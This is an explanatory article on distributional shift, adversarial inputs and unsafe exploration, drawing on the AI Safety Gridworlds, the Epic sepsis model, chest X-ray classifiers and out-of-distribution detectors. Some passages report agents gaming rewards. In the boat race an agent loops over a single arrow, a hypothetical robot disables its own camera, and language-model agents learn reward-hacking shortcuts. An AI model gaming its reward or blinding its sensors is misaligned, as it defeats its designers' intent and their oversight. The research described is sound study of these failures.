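# Distributional shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration: three robustness failures of learned systems

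## What are the three failures, and why are they called robustness failures?

Robustness is a machine-learning system's capacity to keep working acceptably in conditions that its developers did not train it for. These systems learn their behaviour from data, so there are no programmer-written rules that someone could check line by line against an unusual case. AI safety researchers group three failures under robustness. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen to make the system fail. Unsafe exploration is damage that a system does while it is still learning. In all three cases, the system fails even though its designers gave it the objective they wanted.

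### The cleaning robot

The usual illustration is a fictional robot that cleans offices. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it to explain what the paper called accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design.

Suppose the robot has two things to learn. The first is to tell a dirty floor from a clean one, which its developers can teach it with supervised learning. They collect photographs, label each one "dirty" or "clean", and adjust a model until its answers agree with the labels. A loss function scores each answer, with higher scores for worse mistakes, and training lowers the average score. The photographs come from particular offices, cameras and times of day. The training distribution, written $p_0$, describes which inputs and labels these conditions produce and how often.

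The robot must also learn how to move and mop. Nobody can label the right action for every moment, so the developers can use reinforcement learning. The robot (the "agent") acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, to collect more reward over time. To find out which actions lead to more reward, it has to explore, which means taking actions with uncertain results to learn from them.

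Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. In the first group, the designers write down the wrong objective, and a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or disables its own camera so that it finds no mess. In the second, they know the right objective but cannot check it often, as when only a person could confirm that an object on the floor is a lost phone and not rubbish. In the third, the objective is right, and a robot with perfect beliefs would behave well, but it learned from too little data or badly chosen data. Safe exploration and distributional shift belong to this last group. Safe exploration requires a robot to experiment with mopping strategies without ever trying a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Under distributional shift, a robot that learned on factory floors may bring harsh chemicals into an office, or wash the first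 pet it meets there with soap. The 2016 paper lists attacks by an adversary under "Security", with related topics, rather than among its five research problems.

Each of the three failures is about a different quantity, and developers who measure only the usual one will miss it.

| Failure | What developers usually measure | What the failure concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | Average loss under the training distribution: $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}[\ell(f(x),y)]$ | Average loss under another distribution: $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p^*}[\ell(f(x),y)]$ |
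| Adversarial input | Average loss under the training distribution: $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}[\ell(f(x),y)]$ | Loss on the worst permitted version of each input: $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)]$ |
| Unsafe exploration | Expected reward of the final policy: $J(\pi_T)$ | Harm summed over every step of learning: $\sum_{t=1}^{T}c(s_t,a_t)$ |

In the upper two rows, $f$ is the model, $x$ an input, $y$ its correct label, $\ell$ the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the distribution written beneath it. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this average the risk, and defines shift as any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and labels between training and test. A model that minimises the risk under $p_0$ is not guaranteed to have low risk under $p^*$.

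The set $A(x)$ contains every version of $x$ that an attacker may produce. The threat model determines this set by stating what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve, and without a threat model the maximum is undefined. DeepMind (2019) drew the same contrast, explaining that ordinary testing on held-out data reveals average-case performance, whereas robustness requires acceptable performance in the worst case.

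In the bottom row, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, $T$ is the number of learning steps, and $c$ is a cost, a signal separate from reward that measures harm.

Some invented numbers show how much these quantities can differ. Suppose 95% of the training photographs show hard floors and 5% show carpet, and the model misjudges 1% of the hard floors and 20% of the carpets. Its average error is just under 2%. If the robot moves to a building where 80% of the floors are carpeted, the error rises to 16.2%, even though the model hasn't changed. If, for 60 of every 100 photographs, some small sticker in a particular position causes a wrong answer, the error under attack is 60%, even if randomly placed stickers almost never matter. And a robot that finishes training with an excellent mopping policy may have ruined forty sockets along the way, which a test of the finished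 policy would not reveal.

A system may also give no sign that distributional shift is making it fail. Amodei and colleagues report that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones and are often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. They therefore want a model to perform well often under $p^*$ and to detect when it is performing badly.

### Reward and performance in the gridworlds

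"The right objective" is a loose phrase, but a year later *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from DeepMind, gave it a definition that a computer could apply, at least in toy problems. The paper introduced a set of small grid environments, none larger than ten cells by ten, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. Each environment has two scoring functions. The reward function $R$ is the signal the agent receives. The performance function $R^*$, which the agent never sees, scores what the designers actually want, including safety. The problem is one of robustness if the two functions are identical and one of specification if they differ.

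The boat race is a specification problem. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while the performance function measures its progress around the track. An agent that steps back and forth over a single arrow collects as much reward as one that sails laps, and better learning only makes the agent exploit this loophole more reliably. In a robustness problem, the behaviour that earns the most reward is the behaviour the designers want, and the difficulty is getting the agent to behave that way.

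The test gives a clear answer in a gridworld because the researchers wrote both functions. Outside a gridworld, as they point out, $R^*$ exists only implicitly, in what a designer wishes for, so people can disagree about how to classify a given failure. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. This is a robustness problem under the test because the reward was correct, though from outside it looks like the result of a wrong objective.

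Three of the environments match the three failures. In lava world and island navigation, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal cell and loses 1 point for every step. Episodes in all the environments last at most 100 steps.

Lava world tests for distributional shift. The agent has to cross a bridge over a lake of lava, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower than it was in training. Leike and colleagues deliberately did not train the agent on many variants of the map, because it would then have already seen the bridge move. They saw two ways to succeed. An agent can watch where the lava is and react, or follow a fixed route that keeps as far from the lava as possible, so that a small change does no harm.

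The "friend or foe" environment illustrates the adversarial case. The agent enters a room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In the white room, the reward is placed at random. In the green room, a "friend", a program that predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices, puts the reward in the box it expects the agent to pick. In the red room, a "foe" makes the same kind of prediction but puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to pick.

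In the red room, the agent does best by picking each box with equal probability. If it picks the left box with probability $q$, and the foe has estimated $q$ well, it finds the reward with probability $\min(q, 1-q)$, which is highest, at one half, when $q = 1/2$. In the green room, with the friend, the probability is $\max(q, 1-q)$, which reaches 1 if the agent always picks the same box. That policy is the worst one in the red room, where it reduces the probability to 0.

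Island navigation is the exploration problem. A robot that is not waterproof must walk to a goal on an island, and if it enters the water it breaks and the episode ends. At every step the agent receives its distance to the nearest water, which it is supposed to keep above zero both during and after learning.

### What two agents did in 2017

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow. A2C directly learns a probability for each action. Rainbow estimates how much reward each action will lead to and takes the best one, except for a share of random moves that shrinks during training. Each algorithm was trained 20 times for one million steps, from a different random starting point (seed) each time. The researchers then removed the worst-performing quarter of the runs because A2C sometimes collapsed and made the results very noisy. The published curves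 therefore use 15 seeds and make the algorithms look somewhat better than all 20 would have.

In the lava world test, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5. A run that reached the goal in ten moves would score 40, and one that spent all 100 steps bumping into a wall would score −100. Some agents did spend the whole episode bumping into the same wall, and others ran straight at the lava.

Both algorithms learned to reach the goal in island navigation, but each entered the water more than 100 times before it had finished learning. Neither had a way to use the distance signal, so the signal had no effect. This result does not fit neatly with the definition of a robustness problem. The requirement to stay safe during learning is a side constraint outside both $R$ and $R^*$, and violations can be seen only in a separate count of water entries. One could fairly call this a gap in the specification,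 because the designers wanted no broken robots and the reward did not include that requirement.

In the hostile room, Rainbow learned to walk upwards into a wall and stay there until one of its random moves carried it left or right, which made its choice of box unpredictable. This worked reasonably well while random moves were common, but poorly by the end of training, when they made up only 1% of its moves. A2C can represent a random choice directly, and it solved all three rooms almost optimally, though the researchers trained it on each room separately.

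These scores are now dated, but the environments and the definition are still relevant. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units each, which was tiny even for the time. DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, a summary for general readers, calls the poor results unsurprising because neither algorithm was designed for these problems.

### Other ways to divide the field

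The gridworlds included a fourth robustness problem, self-modification. In the whisky and gold environment, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50, but it then takes random actions 90% of the time and has great trouble reaching the gold. Reward and performance coincide, so this counts as a robustness problem by the same test as lava world.

This grouping dates from September 2018, when Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini opened DeepMind's safety research blog with a post that divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. The post put distributional shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration under robustness. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) reports that Ortega and Maini thought the scheme covered enough ground to be useful and expected their views to change. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*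 (2020) illustrates the three categories with a robot vacuum cleaner. If the robot is rewarded for collecting dirt and punctures its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt forever, the specification is at fault. If it breaks a vase because it has never encountered one and has not learned that vases are fragile, it lacks robustness. Whether its owners can understand its policy and switch it off safely is a matter of assurance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories in its introductory briefs for policymakers.

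Other papers group these problems differently. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) has four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety, which covers threats from a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks. Robustness there includes adversaries and "black swans" (rare and extreme events), while detecting unfamiliar inputs falls under monitoring and exploration has no heading of its own. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) treats distributional shift as a safety problem but addresses problems involving an adversary jointly with security, arguing that a thinking opponent calls for different methods than an accident does. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) treats adversarial attacks as a form of robustness problem but puts safe exploration in a separate class.

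Research on the three failures looks more like three literatures than one. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight types of risk. Unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and changing distributions were separate types. Of the three, exploration had the most papers and changing distributions the fewest. In the review's map of which terms occur together in abstracts, reinforcement learning under safety constraints formed one cluster and adversarial attack and defence another. The three failures share a name because the objective is not what went wrong in any of them, but that doesn't mean the same solution will work for all three.

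### Would a capable agent fix these problems by itself?

Leike and colleagues suggested that their distinction gives a reason to put specification problems first. An agent that became more robust would usually collect more reward, so any agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems. Specification problems do not tend to correct themselves in this way, because "a faulty reward function does not incentivize the agent to correct it".

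Part of this is true almost by definition, because where $R$ and $R^*$ coincide, the policy with the highest reward is also the safe one. But this incentive only means that the safe policy would score best, not that training will find it. In lava world, the training reward favours the riskier route, since the shortest path runs beside the lava and a more cautious route loses a point for every extra step. An agent that reads the position of the bridge and one that has memorised a sequence of moves can earn the same reward until the bridge moves, which happens only after training. To act on the incentive, an agent would have to foresee that its surroundings might change, which A2C and Rainbow could not do. An image classifier, which receives no reward in use, could not act on it either.

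Rare events are a harder case because they barely affect an average, even when training includes them. An accident that carries a 1,000-point penalty and happens once in a million episodes lowers the expected return by 0.001 points per episode. An agent can make that up by saving one step every thousand episodes. Hendrycks and colleagues make a related point about incentives in general, which they say favour partly robust systems but tend not to cover rare events outside past experience.

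The learning rule can also cause failures. In the whisky environment, the standard version of Rainbow drinks the whisky. It uses an update called Q-learning, which estimates how good a situation would be if the agent could follow its best policy from then on. The best policy after a drink is still to walk straight to the gold, so the estimate doesn't account for the random moves the agent will actually make. With the same reward but an update called Sarsa, which learns from what the agent actually does next, the same agent learned to avoid the whisky.

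Other evidence supports the 2017 argument. A2C learned to randomise against the foe. Language-model agents in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) learned to avoid the whisky after only one round of reward feedback. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained small language models on text versions of the gridworlds. Training fixed the failure in lava world but not in the boat race, as the 2017 argument would predict. However, some of the models also learned to head for the water in island navigation, where ending the episode quickly saved them step penalties.

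In all of the successes, the agent met the failure repeatedly during training and lost reward each time. That is a much narrower condition than having the right objective. The argument is still a good reason to worry about specification, since more training in the boat race will not stop the agent from cheating, but it gives little reason to expect robustness to improve on its own. For exploration, the condition nearly defeats the purpose, because a robot that learns about electrical outlets by repeatedly ruining them has already done the harm.

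## Why do models fail when the data change?

Training lowers a model's loss only on the training distribution, so its behavior on other data depends on which patterns it learned and how those data differ from the training data.

### What can change

The joint distribution of an input $x$ and its label $y$ can be written in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

The common types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

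In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$ does not. Liu and colleagues, who call this individual selection bias, give the example of a program trained to recognise chairs and bicycles in photographs and then given paintings. The paintings look different from the photographs, but a picture of a chair should still be labelled a chair. A model that had learned $p(y\mid x)$ correctly for every input would remain accurate. Real models learn from limited data and are accurate mainly on kinds of input that were common in training. The cleaning robot that moved to a carpeted building failed for this reason.

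In label shift, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x\mid y)$ does not. Flu is common in January and rare in July, but it causes the same fever and cough in both months.

In concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ itself changes. A model that estimates house prices from size and location will be wrong ten years later because the same house will sell for a different price. More data from the old period won't help, since the old labels will no longer be correct.

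### The same test in a healthier population

Label shift can make a test's positive results much less reliable, even when the test is as accurate as before on ill people and on healthy people. Suppose a test gives a positive result for 90% of ill people (90% sensitivity) and a negative result for 90% of healthy people (90% specificity). The developers try it on 1,000 patients, half of them ill. It flags 450 ill patients and 50 healthy ones, so 90% of its positive results are right.

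A clinic then uses it to screen 1,000 people, of whom only 10 are ill. The test flags 9 of the 10, but also 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of its 108 positive results, about 8%, are right. If $\pi$ is the share of people who are ill, the general formula is

$$P(\text{ill}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

The test's overall accuracy is 90% in both groups, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would see no change. Anyone who knows the new value of $\pi$ can recalculate the probability that a person who tests positive has the disease. That correction fails if the symptoms of the disease have also changed, or if the new clinic defines the disease differently.

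### Shortcut learning

A model is especially vulnerable to shift if it relies on a pattern that holds only in its training data. Researchers call this reliance shortcut learning. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* credits Geirhos and colleagues with formalising shortcut learning as a tendency of deep networks to rely on rules that work on benchmark data but fail when conditions change.

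Models fail when the data change because the loss measures only whether the model's answer matches the label. A model can therefore lower its loss by using any feature that predicts the label, including features that come only from how the data were collected. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology* lists surgical clips, text written on the image and the noise of a particular scanner as features of medical images that a model might use in place of the tumour.

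Suppose that shadows in the lung give the right diagnosis in 80% of the training images, while a marker in the corner of the image gives it in 95%, because the hospital with more sick patients uses that marker. A model that relies on the marker has a lower loss than one that relies on the shadows, so training favours it. At a hospital where the marker is unrelated to illness, the model does no better than guessing.

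### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues measured this effect on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained image classifiers on the first two collections and used Indiana's as an outside test. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% at each of the other two.

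AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5. A classifier trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the same classifier scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. It did better on the mixture because telling the hospitals apart was a good way to predict pneumonia. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture were one clue,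 but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% overall. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With a rate of 5% at both, the classifier scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, which let the classifier use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana.

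The Indiana scores are imprecise because that collection held only 39 cases of pneumonia. In two of the study's five main comparisons, the score on outside data was not significantly lower. The hospitals also differed in more than their pneumonia rates. Mount Sinai's positive labels included cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so the results also reflect some concept shift. The classifier trained on both hospitals still scored higher in Indiana than the two trained on one hospital each, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, although the margins of error overlap. The clearest harm in the natural data was therefore that developers would have greatly overestimated how well the jointly trained classifier would perform in Indiana.

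### Why ordinary testing misses the failure

Developers usually hold back a random part of their data, train on the rest and test on the part the model has not seen. Zech and colleagues did this too, keeping each patient's images in only one part. The procedure catches overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones.

Testing on held-back patients can't reveal a shortcut, because those patients come from the same hospitals, with the same scanners and the same metal tokens. Their average loss estimates the loss under the training distribution $p_0$, while a hospital elsewhere needs to know the loss under its own distribution $p^*$. A bigger test set makes the estimate more precise, but it still doesn't measure the loss under $p^*$. The score of 0.931 came from 30,450 images and had a 95% confidence interval of 0.927 to 0.936, far above the 0.815 scored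 elsewhere. Held-back data can even lead developers to choose the worse model. In the invented example, the model that uses the corner marker would score 95% on held-back data, while the one that uses the lungs would score 80%.

How much a model's error rises on new data can depend on how researchers split the dataset. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, trained models to predict the movements of road users in about 45,000 recorded scenes. When they held out scenes at random, the models' average error in predicting final positions rose by less than 1%. They then held out the 15% of scenes that scored highest for safety relevance, such as those in which several vehicles cross the car's path. The position error rose by 11%, and predicted paths came too close to another road user 26% more often.

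### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records, released a model that scores every hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). So few alerts were right partly because sepsis is uncommon. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about two-thirds would have been right if half the patients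 had sepsis.

Much of the gap in AUC came from a different definition of success rather than from the move to a new hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what to measure. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could just mean that a doctor already suspected sepsis. To the extent that hospitals wanted an early warning and the training labels recorded something else, this part of the gap was a specification problem rather than a robustness problem.

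Later studies found that the model's performance varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. All four systems had adjusted the new version before the test, so the study can't show how well it would work at a new site without adjustment.

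To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the hospital in Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, which supplied data from six hospitals, could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed many cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many false alarms with Michigan's. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, but only 20% of its alerts were correct, compared with 26% at a hospital in Oregon with an AUC of 0.85. Sepsis was more than three times as common at the Oregon hospital, so this is the same effect as in the label-shift calculation.

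Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of the model on the same 198,494 patient visits under three official definitions of sepsis. Only the definition changed, yet the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94.

Medical models sometimes lose little performance when they are moved to another hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies published between 2022 and 2025, and several of the losses it lists are small. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for a model that distinguished COVID-19 from flu on chest scans, and from 0.95 to 0.91 for one that detected prostate cancer. Six studies are too few to show what is typical.

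### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text often face distributional shift, because people write about every subject and new text generators keep appearing. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on four public collections of human and machine text. These simple detectors generally matched or beat more specialised ones as long as the test texts resembled the training texts.

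One model was trained to classify academic writing as human, machine or mixed. In this collection, a new kind of writing reduced its accuracy far more than a new generator did. The model was right on 93.7% of new academic texts and 92.7% of academic texts from generators not seen in training. Its accuracy fell to 72.7% on essays from an English-language exam and to 67.7% on exam essays from unseen generators.

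The losses could be much larger when Shen and colleagues tested a detector on a different collection of texts. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, then measured the share of machine texts it caught. A detector trained on scientific peer reviews caught 99.9% of machine-written reviews, but only 3.4% of the machine texts in MAGE, a collection that covers ten kinds of writing. Flagging texts at random at the same rate would have caught 1%.

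In a milder test, the researchers trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of writing and tested them on the tenth. The average catch rate was 58.8%, down from 80.1% when all ten were in the training data. Even the lower figure is optimistic, because the researchers set each threshold using human texts from the new kind of writing. A fixed threshold would have worked less well. The detectors gave 60.4% of 5,000 human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written, so a teacher who trusted that probability would have wrongly accused most of the human writers. The AUC still averaged 0.934 because it depends only on the order of the scores, and machine texts tended to score even higher than human ones.

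More varied training data did not solve the problem. Detectors trained on several collections of text still did much worse on most left-out collections than detectors trained on those left-out collections. Adapting a detector to a new kind of writing with ten labelled examples each of human and machine text, then combining the adapted detector with the original, raised the average catch rate from 58.8% to 69.0%.

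### Robots whose surroundings change

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a robustness benchmark for robot arms, built on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. The paper tested 17 policies, most of them large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It made 22 kinds of change before the robot started, such as moving an object or the camera, and 20 kinds while the robot was working, such as moving the target or blocking the robot's view. The table gives success rates for six of the policies and the mean of all 17.

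| Policy | No change | Change before the start | Change during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| $\pi_0$ | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| Mean of all 17 | 89.5% | 57.4% | 62.9% |

Some of the failures look like those of the lava-world agents that kept to an old route. When the researchers moved the target object, models still reached for its usual place, and when they removed it, models still made the grasping motion. Models also moved almost exactly as before when the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless text. These failures fit shortcut learning, because in ordinary LIBERO tasks a robot can succeed by repeating a familiar movement. The researchers caution that such examples don't prove the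 models had memorised their movements.

The averages don't show how widely the effect varied between kinds of change. Rewording the instruction usually did little harm. One change to how the robot's actions were carried out reduced 15 of the 17 policies to a success rate of 5% or less, while the other two succeeded 72% and 87% of the time. The averages therefore depend on which changes were tested.

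Combined changes could lower success rates far more than single ones. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.6% of runs under one change and 94.2% under another. If the two changes had caused failures independently, it would have succeeded in about 66% of runs with both, but it succeeded in only 12.5%. Testing one change at a time can therefore badly overstate how well a robot will perform when several things differ at once.

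### When a small drop is not a good sign

In the table, $\pi_0$ lost 25.2 percentage points when the change came before the start, slightly less than MolmoAct2's 26.0. Ranking the two by points lost would put $\pi_0$ first, even though MolmoAct2 still succeeded almost twice as often.

Navarro and colleagues included a deliberately weak model in their traffic experiment. It was given only the car's own past movement, without the map or other road users. On the safety-relevant scenes, its error in predicting the final position rose by 3%, from 10.96 to 11.29 metres. The error of a better model, AutoBot, rose by 21%, but only from 2.76 to 3.35 metres. The weak model hardly got worse because it had never used most of the information that makes these scenes different.

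They therefore give each model two scores. One compares the model's errors with the weak model's, and the other compares them with the errors it makes when the scenes are split at random. The two scores rank the models in almost opposite order.

The weak model, which only extends the car's past path, also helps to show whether the new data are simply harder or easier. When Navarro and colleagues held out unusual road layouts, many of them long and straight, the weak model's error fell by about 5% while AutoBot's rose by 37%. The new roads were easier for the weak model, so harder scenes alone can't explain AutoBot's higher error.

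## Can a model tell when an input is unlike its training data?

A model that fails on unfamiliar data does less harm if something warns its users first. An out-of-distribution input is unlike those the training distribution produces, and an out-of-distribution detector is a program that tries to flag such inputs. Low confidence is an unreliable warning sign, though it is readily available because most classifiers attach a probability to each answer.

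### High confidence far from the training data

Take a linear model that tells cats from dogs. It multiplies each feature of an image by a weight, adds up the results to get a score $s$, and converts the score into a probability:

$$P(\text{dog}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A dog photograph with a score of 2 gets a probability of 0.88. An input three times as far along the same direction scores 6 and gets 0.998, though it may resemble nothing in the training data. The score measures how far an input lies on the dog side of the boundary between the classes, not how far it is from the training examples, and the regions furthest from the boundary may contain no examples at all. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-dog classifier may confidently misclassify an airplane that shares the features it uses to separate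 cats from dogs.

Better calibration does not solve this. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Developers often calibrate a classifier by dividing its scores by a constant, called the temperature, chosen using held-back data. A temperature of 2 turns the scores of 2 and 6 into 1 and 3, and the probabilities into 0.73 and 0.95, so the strange input still gets the more confident answer. Calibration on held-back data is also weak evidence of calibration under another distribution, as with the text detectors that gave most human texts at least a 95% probability of being machine-written.

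### Four ways to score an input

A detector computes a number from each input and raises an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence, the maximum softmax probability. If $z_k$ is the score that the network gives to class $k$, this is

$$\text{MSP}(x)=\max_k\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and a low value raises the alarm.

The energy score uses the same class scores differently:

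$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

A high energy suggests that an input is unlike the training data. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, while energy also depends on their overall level. Scores of 10 and 8 give the same confidence as scores of 2 and 0, which is 0.88, but the energies are −10.1 and −2.1. Energy can therefore reveal an input that gets low scores for every class. It doesn't help with the strange input in the linear example, where scores of 6 and 0 give an energy of −6.0 and make the input look more ordinary than a real dog.

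Feature distance can catch that input. The last hidden layer of a network represents an input as a list of numbers, $h(x)$, called its features. The Mahalanobis distance compares them with the average features $\mu_c$ of each training class:

$$D(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features usually vary around their class average. With a single feature, $D$ is the square of the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average. If dogs score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, an input that scores 6 is four standard deviations away, so its distance is 16. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance from the input to the $k$-th closest training example.

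Distance helps only if the network has learned features that distinguish the new inputs from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two had very similar features, and the Mahalanobis detector did barely better than guessing.

An ensemble consists of several models that developers train separately on the same task. If the models disagree about an input, their training data probably did not settle the answer. With $M$ models, class probabilities $p_m$ and an average prediction $\bar p$, the disagreement is

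$$I(x)=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

where the entropy $H$ is highest when all classes are equally likely. If one model is 99% sure of "cat" and another is 99% sure of "dog", the disagreement is 0.64. If both say 50–50, it is zero, because the models agree that the picture is ambiguous. Li and colleagues object that models with more training data agree more, even on kinds of input they have never seen. In their experiment with a statistical approximation of an ensemble, detection got worse as the training set grew.

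### How well detectors work

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the same metric as the AUC used for the medical models, given here as a percentage. It measures how often the detector ranks an out-of-distribution input as more unusual than an ordinary one, and random guessing scores 50%.

A user also needs to know the false alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags. At a rate of 5%, the detector raises 50,000 false alarms on a million ordinary inputs. If it also sees 1,000 out-of-distribution inputs and catches 600 of them, only about 1.2% of its alarms are correct.

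*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods and found that none was consistently best. The table gives AUROC for four simple detectors on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). "Near" inputs are harder to tell from ordinary ones than "far" inputs are.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
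| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |

Newer versions of the Mahalanobis detector do much better, but there are also harder tests. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built one from 655 mislabelled ImageNet photographs whose subjects belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, labelled as an electric ray. These photographs come from the same collection as the ordinary ones, so a detector can't pick them out by a difference in photographic style.

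Among pairings of eight ImageNet classifiers with 21 detectors, the best caught 35.6% of the 655 images at a false alarm rate of 5%. The test also included 48,365 ordinary images, so that pairing raised about 2,400 false alarms and 233 correct ones. Even with models that match pictures to text, no combination caught more than 49%. These images had already misled ImageNet's annotators, so they are probably harder than most new objects a classifier would be given.

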